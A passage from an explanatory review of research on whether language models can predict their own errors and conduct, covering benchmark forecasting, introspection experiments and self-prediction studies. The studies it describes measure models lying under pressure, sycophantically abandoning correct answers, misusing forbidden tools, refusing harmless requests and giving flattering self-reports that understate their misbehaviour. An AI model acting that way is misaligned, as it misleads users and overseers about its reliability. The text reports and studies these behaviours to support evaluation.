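Kim and Moon tested records without a simulated user. They showed each model up to 15 of its earlier questions for a type of task, with its answers and whether each was correct. The average gap between forecast and actual accuracy fell from 22 to 12 points, but repeating the share of correct answers in the record would have missed by only 9. When the models saw the same questions and answers without the marks, the gap fell only to 19 points, so they learned little from rereading their own work. Feedback from real users would be more useful than no marks and less useful than complete marks, though it could perhaps be worse than no marks if users praise wrong answers. LADDER included no real users, so its proportions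 of silence and error reflect the simulation more than any particular company's customers.

### Predicting the next questions

Most of the scores in LADDER measure how well a profile describes answers the model has already given, but a team choosing what to check next month needs a profile that predicts new answers. Yin and colleagues tested how well profiles do this for six small Qwen models, which could use tools while they answered. For each subject, they tested a profile based on the first four questions against the next four.

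A single average of the earlier results gave the best predictions for three of the models. For the other three, a separate estimate for each subject did better by 0.2, 3.5 and 5.2 points. The model's own prior was never the best method, and it beat the single average for only one model. For the smallest model, it was off by 45 points.

Four questions per subject are too few to show which method is best. Even a forecaster who knew that a model's real accuracy in a subject was 70% would miss its measured accuracy on four questions by about 19 points on average. The best method for each Qwen model missed by between 17 and 24 points, so most of that error could be chance. With 100 new questions per subject, the same forecaster would miss by less than 4 points, and a test of that size could show whether a model's profile helps to find its future errors.

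## Forecasting a benchmark score from a description, and rating one's own general ability

In LADDER, the models made their first forecasts from little more than a list of subject names. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, gave models fuller descriptions of tests, covering the question format, sources and scoring but not the questions themselves, and asked them to predict published benchmark scores. The best forecaster, GPT-5, missed by about 15 points on average, which was better than human experts did. But nearly all the scores belonged to older models, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well GPT-5 can predict its own scores.

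### Predicting a published score

Park and colleagues took individual scores from tables of results in research papers. Each score was for one model on one benchmark in one configuration, and they converted it to a scale from 0 to 100. If the benchmark came from an earlier paper, a program found that paper too. For example, a study of GPT-4 on abstract reasoning puzzles reported a score of 0.30, which they converted to 30, and an earlier paper explained how the puzzles worked.

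A language model then read the papers and wrote a description of each test. The descriptions covered the task, the source of the data, the scoring method, the style of prompt, and features that affect difficulty, such as the number of possible answers. They left out the benchmark's name and all results. The collection, PRECOG, has 2,290 descriptions with scores, from 1,519 papers. People checked 30 of the descriptions and found no benchmark names or results in them.

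Removing the names would achieve little if GPT-5 had been trained on the papers, so 1,523 of the scores come from papers published in 2025, after its training cutoff. The researchers also avoided GPT-5's built-in web search in the main experiments, because an audit found that it made about 70% of the source papers identifiable. The table shows the mean absolute error, the average distance in points between forecast and score.

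| Forecaster | Papers from 2023–2024 | Papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The overall average, every time | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Text embeddings, nearest neighbours | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| Text embeddings, decision trees | 20.3 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.6 |

The two embedding methods convert each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and learn to predict scores from those numbers. They trained on the real scores of nine-tenths of the collection and forecast the remaining tenth, but they did barely better than guessing the overall average every time. GPT-5 had no such examples, yet its error was 31% lower than that of guessing the average on the older papers and 37% lower on the 2025 papers. Its accuracy therefore doesn't seem to come from remembering published results, although the correlation between its forecasts and the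 real scores fell from 0.69 on the older papers to 0.62 on the 2025 papers.

Six graduate students and a professor, all specialists in language processing and machine learning, each forecast 20 accuracy scores from descriptions. Their forecasts were off by an average of 19.6 points, compared with 13.6 for GPT-5 on the same 140 scores.

GPT-5's confidence also gave some indication of how close its forecasts were. Among results measured by accuracy, its average error fell to 9.9 points when the researchers kept only its most confident forecasts. Some of this improvement may have arisen because scores on those tests varied less than scores on the rest. If so, forecasting the same score for every test would also have produced smaller errors on them.

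To check more strictly for leakage, Park and colleagues forecast results from new papers. Over 19 days in September 2025, a program collected new papers each day, wrote the descriptions and obtained GPT-5's forecasts before search engines had indexed the papers. On the resulting 79 results from 52 papers, GPT-5 missed by 15.0 points without web search and 14.0 with it, compared with 25.5 for the overall average. The researchers discarded any forecast where the search had found the paper itself.

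This rules out memory, but the descriptions could still leak the results. The model that wrote each description could see the finished paper, including the score, so its choice of which difficulties to mention could hint at the result even without any numbers. The September test has the same weakness because its descriptions were made in the same way. Someone planning a benchmark would have to write the description without knowing the result, and GPT-5 might forecast less accurately from it.

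An error of 15 points is also large given how few graded tasks are needed to match it. If a model's true accuracy on some population of tasks is 60%, grading seven or eight tasks chosen at random would give an estimate that misses by 14 or 15 points on average, and grading 16 would match the accuracy of GPT-5's confident forecasts. A forecast from a description is therefore most useful before any tasks exist, for example to someone deciding whether a planned test will be too easy.

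### From other models' scores to one's own

The scores in PRECOG belong mainly to GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A forecaster can do well on them by knowing the research literature, with no knowledge of its own abilities. To forecast its own score, it would need something more:

own score = typical score of other models on this test + own advantage over them

PRECOG tests knowledge of the first term, with one exception. GPT-5 read a description of the PRECOG experiment and predicted that its own average error would be 16.0 points. The actual figure was 14.7, but a single forecast could easily be that close by luck.

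The second term may be harder for a model to learn. GPT-5 forecast GPT-4's scores slightly better than GPT-4o's, with an error of 13.9 points against 15.2, and Park and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-5's training text contained more of GPT-4's results. If so, GPT-5's own scores should be even harder for it to forecast, because nobody had published any when its training text was collected. A model can come out months after its training text ends. Claude Fable 5 was released in June 2026, but its knowledge ends in January, according to the programmer Willison.

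### Models that do not know which model they are

In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) tested how recent Claude and OpenAI models describe themselves. Variengien calls the findings quick experimental results, and they are better evidence for the general pattern than for the size of any effect.

The first test was to ask each model to guess which AI model it was. Models could give several answers, with a probability for each. They had no system prompt, the hidden instructions that normally include a chatbot's name. The models could identify their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their tier or version. For example, a Claude model could not identify whether it was a Haiku, a Sonnet or an Opus, or whether it was Opus 5 or Opus 5.5.

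Variengien also asked the models to estimate their own score on the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a measure of general ability. The research group Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single scale, and a model scores higher if it does well on the harder ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Recent models underestimated their scores, as many strong models had underestimated their accuracy on LADDER's exam subjects. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores, although Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models and Fable 5.2 is one of the two models at the top of the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

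Lack of information about its tier could be enough to make a model give the same answer as a much weaker model in the same family. Suppose a Claude model assigns equal probability to being any of three models, which score 140, 150 and 160. Its best estimate of its own score is 150 whichever one it is, so the strongest model will underestimate its score by 10 points and the weakest will overestimate its score by 10.

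This doesn't explain why recent models tend to guess too low. But suppose the model's information about the three tiers is also out of date, with scores of 130, 140 and 150. Its estimate is then 140, which is correct for the weakest model and 20 points too low for the strongest. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, so a 20-point error would mean underestimating that length by a factor of about 16.

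Some of the error may also come from the scale. To estimate its own index score, a model needs information about what the numbers mean as well as about its own ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* set out the method behind the index in December 2025, so training text that ends a month later can contain very little about it. Asking models whether they would beat a particular older model on a familiar test would avoid this problem.

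A model could not work out its error rate on a particular job from its index score alone. Hong tried six models on real work at Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index.

### What the models learned from testing themselves

Variengien then let the models browse the web freely and write and run code to test their own abilities. Their estimates barely changed. Most of the change came from models working out when their training text ended and concluding that they must have been released after that date.

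That is a sensible inference, but it concerns the date, not the model's performance. A Haiku and a Fable with the same cutoff could both make it and would raise their estimates by the same amount. It could correct an estimate that was too low for recent models in general, but it wouldn't help distinguish a strong model from a weak one.

Models may have been able to make better use of the opportunity than they did. A useful self-test requires finding questions of the right difficulty, answering them, grading the answers and looking up how other models did on the same questions. A model that solves ten problems learns little about its rank if it doesn't know whether weaker models solve them too. When someone else does the grading, models can use the results, as GPT-5.5 did with the correct verdicts in LADDER.

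### Is the training text to blame?

Variengien suggests that a model's picture of itself comes more from text about earlier AI systems than from its own behaviour. During reinforcement learning, modern models attempt huge numbers of difficult tasks and get rewards for success, yet they seem not to remember having been able to do them. The text about AI systems in their training data describes the weaker models that existed when it was written.

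If this is right, models trained on the same text should rate themselves alike even when their abilities differ, as Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 did. Models should underestimate themselves more when AI improves quickly between the end of their training text and their release. A small new model that is weaker than last year's best models should overestimate itself. Most of the weaker models in LADDER overestimated their accuracy, which offers some support for this last prediction.

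Other results fit this explanation less well. GPT-5.2 Codex's forecasts for hard software repairs averaged twice its actual success rate, whereas text about weaker coding models should have made it too pessimistic. The explanation could still hold for ratings of general ability, if those differ from judgments about a particular repair, but it would not cover the forecasts that people would use to plan work.

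Evidence on factual knowledge is also mixed. Nie (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, such as month-end stock prices and interest-rate decisions. In a version of the test that controlled for easy guesses, GPT-5 answered 76% correctly but claimed to know only 38%. It was right on 61% of the facts it said it didn't know, compared with about 27% expected by chance. This could reflect an outdated idea of how much it knows, based on older models whose knowledge stopped earlier. But such an idea should also make models stop claiming knowledge too early, and some models claimed to know facts dated up to seven quarters after their measured knowledge ended.

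GPT-5's claims were still informative. If the three percentages cover the same facts, it must have been right on practically all the facts it claimed to know:

(76% − 62% × 61%) ÷ 38% ≈ 100%

Sorting the facts by whether GPT-5 claimed to know them would then give an AUROC of about 0.75.

A more direct test of Variengien's explanation would use versions of one model saved at different points during reinforcement learning. All the versions would have been trained on the same text about earlier AI systems, but the later ones would be more capable. If they all gave themselves the same rating, that would support the explanation. If the later versions rated themselves higher without being told their results, their ratings must reflect some information about their own performance. This is possible at least with special training. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms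 of Metacognition*, found that models trained to predict their own accuracy learned to track it on questions close to the training data.

Developers may also have trained their models to be modest. To separate modesty from outdated information, a researcher could tell a Claude model which model it is, then ask it to rate itself and the strongest Claude model on the market, without saying that the two are the same. Outdated text should make both ratings too low, while a model that had only learned modesty would rate the strongest model correctly and itself too low. The researcher has to identify the model first because a Claude model that thinks it might be a Haiku has good reason to give itself a lower score.

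## Whether a model predicts itself better than another model can

A model that predicts its own accuracy well may be using only what anyone could learn from its record. To test for privileged access, researchers have to compare it with another model that has the same information. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) did this by training two models to predict how one of them would answer. That model predicted its own answers better than the other model did, but later experiments have found little or no such advantage in predicting which answers will be right.

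### The two-model test

The questions in this experiment describe a prompt and ask about the model's answer to it, for example "What is the second character of your output?" If the prompt asks for the next country in a list and the model would answer "Honduras", the correct prediction is "o". The model has to give the letter straight away, without writing out the country first.

Binder and colleagues recorded Llama 70B's answers to many prompts, then trained both Llama and GPT-4o on these records to predict features of Llama's answers. They tested both models on new prompts, then repeated the experiment with both models predicting GPT-4o's answers instead.

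| Answers to predict | Accuracy of Llama 70B | Accuracy of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B's | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o's | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Each model was the better predictor of its own answers, and Binder and colleagues infer that it had information about itself that the records didn't contain. Testing in both directions helps to separate this from general ability. Suppose each score is the sum of the predictor's skill, the predictability of the answers, and a bonus for predicting oneself. Skill and predictability then cancel out of this difference:

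self-prediction bonus = ½ × [(48.5 + 49.4) − (31.8 + 36.6)] ≈ 15 points

That is a large bonus, although both models were still wrong about their own answers more than half the time.

If a model's predictions depend on how it works now, they should change when its behaviour does. The researchers trained GPT-4o further to answer some prompts differently. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, even though it had been trained to predict only the old behaviour.

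Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. It would start to work out its answer, then report a detail such as its second letter. This would explain why the advantage didn't appear for longer answers, which a model can't work out before it starts writing. For some features of longer answers, the trained models did no better than guessing the most common behaviour. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway them. A model predicting itself was right 74.5% of the time, and another model predicting it was right 76.5% of the time.

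Simulating its own answers would give a model only limited help in forecasting its errors. A model that has worked out that it would answer "Honduras" can report the second letter, but it still has to judge whether the answer is correct. A software repair with dozens of tool calls is also far too long to simulate in advance.

### Self-knowledge or similarity

Llama's advantage over GPT-4o might come from similarity alone. If a company trained Llama 70B again on the same text, from a different random starting point, this twin would share many of the original's tendencies. It might predict the original's answers much better than GPT-4o could, even without access to the original. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) raised this objection and tested it on 21 open models, some of which were twins of this kind.

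Researchers tested models on pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which was grammatical. For each pair, they measured the probability the model assigned to each sentence and asked it which sentence was better English. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model. The answers did match similar models' probabilities more closely than dissimilar models'. But after the researchers accounted for similarity, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than another model's. An experiment on choosing the next word gave the same result.

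These models had no training in self-prediction, so the study doesn't show that a trained twin would have matched Llama in Binder and colleagues' test. The follow-up with GPT-4o doesn't rule that out, because a twin with the same extra training might also have predicted the new answers. The distinction matters little in practice to a support team, which is unlikely to have a twin of its model. If the model predicts its own errors better than the other available models do, the team should use its predictions, whatever the explanation.

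Researchers also disagree about whether a model introspects when it judges its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its next word. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, had a Gemini model write a short sentence and then judge from it whether the temperature was high or low. They count this as a minimal kind of introspection if the temperature causes the report. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that anyone who read the sentence could make the same judgment. They call a process introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

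In one set of tests, four GPT and Gemini models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence, whatever the real setting. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and overall they did no better than chance. But temperature is especially hard for a model to sense. Software applies it after the network has calculated the probabilities for the next word, so the network can detect it only through the words already chosen. Failing this test is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can tell that it doesn't know a fact.

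### Predicting which answers will be right

Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, came closer to forecasting errors. They asked 15 models to sort MMLU questions, four at a time, by how hard each would be for the model itself. A question the model got right counted as easier than one it got wrong. If it got both right or both wrong, the question with the shorter answer counted as easier. Larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and smaller ones about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Reasoning didn't help, as four reasoning models averaged 68.3% and four similar models without reasoning averaged 68.7%.

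However, most of these comparisons depended on answer length. The reasoning models got 88.2% of the questions right. If their mistakes were spread randomly over the groups, only about 2 × 0.882 × 0.118 = 21% of pairs contained one right and one wrong answer, and length decided the other 79%. A model can guess that an algebra problem will need a longer answer than a geography question without knowing anything about itself. The researchers also didn't ask other models to make the same predictions, so the benchmark can't show whether a model predicts itself better than another model can.

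The benchmark's other two tests asked models to predict which words they would associate with a given word and whether they would answer a sensitive request. The best model, o4-mini, correctly predicted 63% of the word associations. Gemini 2.5 Pro made correct predictions for only 32% of the requests, although replies in the wrong format counted as mistakes.

*Generalized Correctness Models* trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama would answer an MMLU question correctly. Llama's predictions were 77.6% accurate and Qwen's were 78.2%, so there was no sign that Llama had an advantage in predicting itself. But Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate. The two accuracy figures therefore give little evidence that either model had learned which questions Llama would miss.

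An advantage in self-prediction is hard to detect in tests like this because models tend to fail on the same questions, so one model can predict another's failures well just by predicting its own. To get around this problem, *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, based on either its own or another model's activations while reading the question. Over whole test sets, a model's own activations were mostly no better than another model's. On average, two models had the same result, right or wrong, on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. Where their results differed, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics.

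The size of that 5% is hard to interpret. An outside model's activations may contain information about whether that model itself will succeed, which would mislead the outside probe on questions where the two models' results differ. Using only those questions therefore puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. However, this could happen only if activations contain something more specific than a question's general difficulty, so the models seem to have some private information about which facts they know.

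Language models don't seem to express much knowledge of their own particular abilities in words. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could solve each question in six benchmarks. When one model in a pair said yes and the other said no, the one that said yes did better only slightly more often than chance, and on most benchmarks this advantage disappeared among models of similar accuracy.

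When the researchers read the models' reasoning on mathematics, they found that the reasoning models had often solved the problem in order to decide whether they could solve it, which explained why mathematics had looked like an exception. When both models in a pair were reasoning models, a difference in confidence no longer predicted which would do better.

Moran and Whiting also compared each model's own judgments with the average judgment of all the models. On one set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o's judgments predicted its successes with an AUROC of 0.63, while the average reached 0.74. The average did better in six of seven such comparisons, and the seventh was nearly a tie. Averaging reduces noise, so the average could do better even if each model had some private information. The comparison of pairs is better evidence against privileged access, though a yes or no answer could still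 hide a small difference in confidence.

### Noticing internal states

A more direct approach is to change a model's internal state and test whether it can report the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) measured how Claude's activations changed in response to a concept, such as text in capital letters, then added that pattern to the activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. It reported the injection before writing anything related to the concept, so the report couldn't have been based on its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

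*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions what models detect when they report tampering with their activations. The researchers tested four open models and added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model toward a concept. The models often reported tampering in these trials too, so they may be detecting that something is unusual without distinguishing a change inside the network from a strange prompt. Detecting unusual states could still help a model forecast its errors if those states often preceded mistakes, but these experiments didn't test that.

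Lindsey also points out that a model may know what it knows without introspection. In earlier work on how a Claude model processes names, the mechanism for recognising familiar names seemed to operate separately from the one that retrieved facts about the person. A model could use the first mechanism to answer "Do I know about this scientist?" without checking what it can retrieve. It might then be confident about the scientist's birthplace because the name is familiar, and still get it wrong. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) successfully trained models to predict whether they knew an answer, and the same kind of shortcut might explain that success.

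Such a shortcut could still give the model privileged access, since another model might recognise different names. Whether a model introspects is therefore a separate question from whether it has privileged access, and a team that wants a forecast needs to answer only the second.

### Training models to predict their own behaviour

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested a wider range of self-predictions, using nine types of question. These include how likely the model is to answer a problem correctly and whether a change to a prompt would change its answer. In one example, adding a misleading statement to a school mathematics problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had predicted that their answers would stay the same.

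Zeng and colleagues score the predictions by subtracting the accuracy of a simple rule based on the model's overall behaviour. If edits change a model's answers only 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" is 95% accurate but earns a skill score of zero. Current models have some skill by this measure, but more capable models don't consistently score higher.

The researchers then trained three open models with rewards for accurate predictions about themselves. They drew the training questions from about 100 datasets and kept the four test datasets separate. Average skill improved in all three models, and training on one type of question often helped with others.

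This improvement doesn't seem to depend on privileged access. When Zeng and colleagues trained models to predict how often a change would alter an answer, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. A stronger predictor can do better even if the weaker one has some private information, so it is useful to compare models in both directions. Self-prediction had an advantage between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, but the results were inconsistent overall. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, also trained models to predict the effects of changes to their prompts, and found that a model trained on another model's behaviour did as well as one trained on its own behaviour.

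*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It reports that models' explanations of their own answers were more useful for predicting their behaviour than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. Some models could draw on their own earlier reasoning, which the other models didn't have, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning. A good explanation of one answer might help a reviewer judge similar cases, but it isn't an estimate of how often the model will be wrong.

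### Forecasting errors without privileged access

A forecast can be useful even if the model has no private knowledge of itself. Suppose the support team's model and another model each get 600 of 1,000 tickets right, and their results agree on 80% of the tickets. Then both models are right on 500 tickets, both are wrong on 300, and each fails 100 that the other solves. A forecaster with only the other model's results could correctly predict a total of 400 errors. If the team checked the 400 tickets that the other model failed, it would find 300 of its own model's errors. The forecaster's AUROC would be 0.79.

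A model won't know another model's exact results, but it may have learned from its training text which tasks are hard for AI systems. Blandfort and Pawar compared models' self-predictions with predictions about AI agents in general, and found that much of what models state about themselves seems to be this kind of general knowledge. Training a model on its own graded answers can add information about its particular record, but another model could learn from that record too.

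Privileged access would help the team find the other 100 errors, which are peculiar to its own model. It would also help when outside evidence is missing or out of date, such as just after a model's release or after an update that changes which tasks it fails. In Binder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's predictions partly followed a change in its behaviour without any new record of its answers. If a model's predictions of its own errors did the same, the team could identify likely errors before anyone had graded the model's new work.

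A model's warning that it may fail a task has to take less compute than doing the task. A reasoning model that solves a task to find out whether it can solve it may give a good estimate, but it has already done the work. To find out whether the model's own forecast adds anything, a team can give another model the same tasks and past results and ask it to forecast the first model's errors. If the two forecasts are equally accurate, the team can use whichever costs less to run.

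## Comparing self-prediction with prediction about AI agents in general

A model can serve as its own control for self-knowledge by answering the same question about AI agents in general. If that answer predicts the model's behaviour just as well, asking it about itself has added nothing. Blandfort and Pawar tried this on nine evaluations in *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026). Eight concern conduct, such as lying under pressure or breaking an airline's rules when a customer insists. The ninth concerns accuracy on exam questions, which is closest to an error rate. They tested six small or mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran the last three both with reasoning off and with a little reasoning, and counted each setting as a separate model, for a total of twelve.

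### Conditions, rates and correlations

The evaluation of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, shows how the scoring works. Blandfort and Pawar had a model answer 20 MMLU questions in each of 57 subjects. After each answer, the user insisted that a different option was correct. Each subject is a condition, and the model's rate in that condition is the share of its right answers that it gave up. For a self-report, the researchers described the exchange, named the subject, and asked the model in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer.

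The score is the correlation between the forecasts fᵢ and the measured rates aᵢ over all the conditions:

r = Σ(fᵢ − f̄)(aᵢ − ā) ÷ √(Σ(fᵢ − f̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

where f̄ and ā are the averages. Suppose a model gives up 20% of its right answers in law, 40% in physics and 60% in history. Forecasts of 5%, 10% and 15% are much too low, but they earn a perfect 1 because they rise in step with the rates. Forecasts of 60%, 40% and 20% earn −1. Forecasting 40% for every subject gets the average exactly right and scores 0.

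Each measured rate comes from at most 20 answers, so even a forecaster who knew the true rates would be kept by chance from reaching a correlation of 1. The researchers simulated repeated measurements to estimate their reliability, which is how well two of them would agree. The square root of the reliability is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could expect. For example, a reliability of 0.64 gives a ceiling of 0.8. The researchers dropped any combination of model and evaluation with a reliability below 0.5.

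They also held out some conditions as a test set. For sycophancy, they used 34 of the subjects to choose the wording of their questions and held out the other 23. Before scoring any forecasts on the held-out conditions, they wrote down 13 results they expected. Nine held, one held in part and three failed.

### Asking about AI agents in general

The table shows average correlations on the held-out conditions, for all nine evaluations and for exam accuracy alone.

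| Basis of the forecast | All nine evaluations | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Description, asked about itself | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Description, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact items, asked about itself | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Exact items, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.83 |

The models could barely predict in which conditions they would misbehave or fail when they were given only a description. They did better when they saw the exact items, such as the 20 questions and the user's objections, and forecast their behaviour on one item at a time. The average of these forecasts became the forecast for the condition. But the models predicted just as well when they were asked about AI agents in general with the same items. The difference was 0.03 in favour of the general question, with a 95% interval from 0.10 in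 its favour to 0.03 against it.

When the models were also given a record of their own measured rates in other conditions, the correlation rose to 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, reached 0.29 with the same records. Sonnet 4 might just be better at interpreting the records, so Blandfort and Pawar had each of the six smaller models make predictions from each of the six records. The models predicted no better from their own record (0.24) than from another model's (0.25).

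A model might answer the general question as if it were about itself, because the original text described the situation as happening to "you" and only switched to other agents at the end. The researchers therefore rewrote the text in the third person. On the conditions they used for tuning, the exact items gave correlations of 0.37 for the question about the model itself and 0.38 for the question about a typical agent.

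When asked what agents in general would do, a model could still work out what it would do itself and report that. Questions about itself and about agents in general would then predict its behaviour equally well because both answers drew on self-knowledge. If so, a model's forecasts should fit its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour. The fit was 0.27 for its own behaviour and 0.25 for other models', so there was little evidence of such self-knowledge. The average of the other models' forecasts about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own forecast did, at 0.35.

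After accounting for how other models behaved, self-predictions from the exact items still had a small correlation (0.12) with a model's behaviour, mostly because of the sycophancy and discrimination evaluations. This might reflect self-knowledge, or it might come from a reading of the items that would have predicted many models' behaviour but that the other models' average did not capture.

### Predicting accuracy in exam subjects

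In the accuracy evaluation, the models answered 20 MMLU questions in each subject. Knowing the questions raised the correlation for self-prediction from 0.06 to 0.43, but asking about AI agents in general gave nearly the same correlation, 0.40. When Blandfort and Pawar scored only the order of the subjects, both correlations were 0.40.

On the 34 tuning subjects, the models' forecasts fitted their own accuracies better than other models' accuracies by 0.17. On the 23 held-out subjects, this advantage shrank to 0.03. Without the held-out subjects, the study might have reported that models have some special knowledge of their own abilities.

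Very little variation on this test could have revealed such knowledge. A model's accuracy in a subject has three parts:

accuracy in a subject = model's average + subject's shared difficulty + model's own deviation

A model's average does not affect the correlation because it is the same in every subject. Of the reliable variation that remained, only about 4% came from the models' own deviations. Most of the rest was shared, since subjects that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the others. All the models also answered the same 20 questions per subject, so an unusually difficult selection in law would have lowered every model's law score.

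Suppose a model's true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points across subjects. The 4% of variance specific to that model would then correspond to a standard deviation of only 2 points, because √0.04 = 0.2. Predictions based on perfect knowledge of the shared difficulties, and nothing about this model in particular, would have a correlation of √0.96, or about 0.98, with its true accuracies. Perfect self-knowledge could raise that correlation by only 0.02, which is far too little to detect with 23 subjects and 20 questions in each.

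So the near-tie between the two questions is little evidence for or against privileged access on this evaluation. The comparison is more informative where models differ more. The model-specific share was 62% in PropensityBench, a test of whether agents misuse forbidden tools under pressure, and 76% in the test of discrimination.

The low scores are still discouraging for a team that wants to know where its model is weak. A model could have scored high by knowing only the difficulties that models share, but the models scored far lower, especially when given only the subjects' names. In a variation run on the tuning subjects, the six smaller models also forecast one another's accuracies by name. The other five all predicted Llama 3.3's accuracies better than Llama 3.3 did when asked about itself by name.

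### Using other models' results

Other models' results were the best predictor in seven of the nine evaluations, which makes them a demanding baseline for any self-forecast. They have an advantage over a self-report because they come from graded answers to the same questions the model is about to face, while the model writes its self-report knowing only the name of the subject. Even a model that sees the questions has to judge their difficulty without seeing any graded answers.

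The method gets its advantage from other models' graded answers, so it is limited to tasks where those exist. A support team rarely has them for next month's tickets, and if it had the correct answers, it could grade its own model directly. The method is more useful when someone has already published results on similar work. A team could then use those results to predict where a newly released model will be weak before testing it.

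Existing test results can sometimes be used to predict accuracy on tasks that nobody has graded. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested models on mathematics problems in many languages, then used model size and language features to predict their accuracy in a language left out of the fit. The forecasts were off by 3.2 points for the average accuracy in a language and by about 6 points for a particular model's accuracy. Language features accounted for 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the variation in how particular models did in particular languages. Apertus-70B, for instance, scored 23% in English against a forecast of 75%.

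A team using Apertus would have planned very badly if it had relied on that forecast. The experiment didn't ask the models for forecasts, so we don't know whether a forecast from Apertus would have given any warning.

### Flattering answers

Asking a model about itself didn't improve the order of its forecasts, but it did change their level. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models forecast rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, and 9 points lower when given the exact items. On exams, where a high rate is good, models forecast higher accuracy for themselves, by 7 points when given the subjects' names and by 2 points when given the exact questions.

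The models' replies suggest one reason. When asked about themselves, the models often stated a policy, such as that they would not do something, and forecast exactly zero, whereas they estimated a frequency when asked about a typical agent. In a test of the wording on the six smaller models, 72% of answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% of those about agents in general. Telling the models more about the measurement made this worse in some cases. For example, one evaluation offers more points for an exam answer that the model believes is wrong. When the researchers stated this explicitly, one Gemini model's average forecast of its own rate fell from 75% to zero.

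Flattering self-reports can be more accurate than forecasts about agents in general. On the same exam with misleading points, the original self-reports were only 2 points too low on average, while the forecasts for agents in general were 31 points too high. Across all nine evaluations, asking about agents in general reduced the average bias from 19 points too low to 7 points too low, but the forecasts were no more accurate overall. They missed by an average of 27 points in either direction, compared with 25 for the self-reports.

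The reported average bias also leaves out some cases in which a model correctly forecast that it would never show a behaviour. GPT-5.5 never misused a forbidden tool in the held-out conditions of PropensityBench, as it had forecast. Blandfort and Pawar excluded this case because a correlation requires some variation in behaviour, so the average covers only cases in which the behaviour sometimes occurred.

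Other research has also found flattering self-reports. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), 24 models rated themselves 77.5% altruistic on a rescaled questionnaire but made the altruistic choice 65.6% of the time. The gap was more than 5 points for 18 of them. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, since a questionnaire score of 77.5% is not a forecast that 77.5% of choices will be altruistic.

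Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, used correlations to avoid having to match scales. The models answered a questionnaire about habits particular to language models, such as refusing harmless requests, and 151 people rated samples of the models' writing. The correlation between the self-reports and the people's ratings averaged 0.09 and was highest for verbosity, at 0.40. On one trait, responsiveness, the self-reports agreed much better with ratings by other language models (0.53) than with people's ratings (0.18). Having a second model confirm a self-report may therefore give false reassurance.

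### Stronger models and extra training

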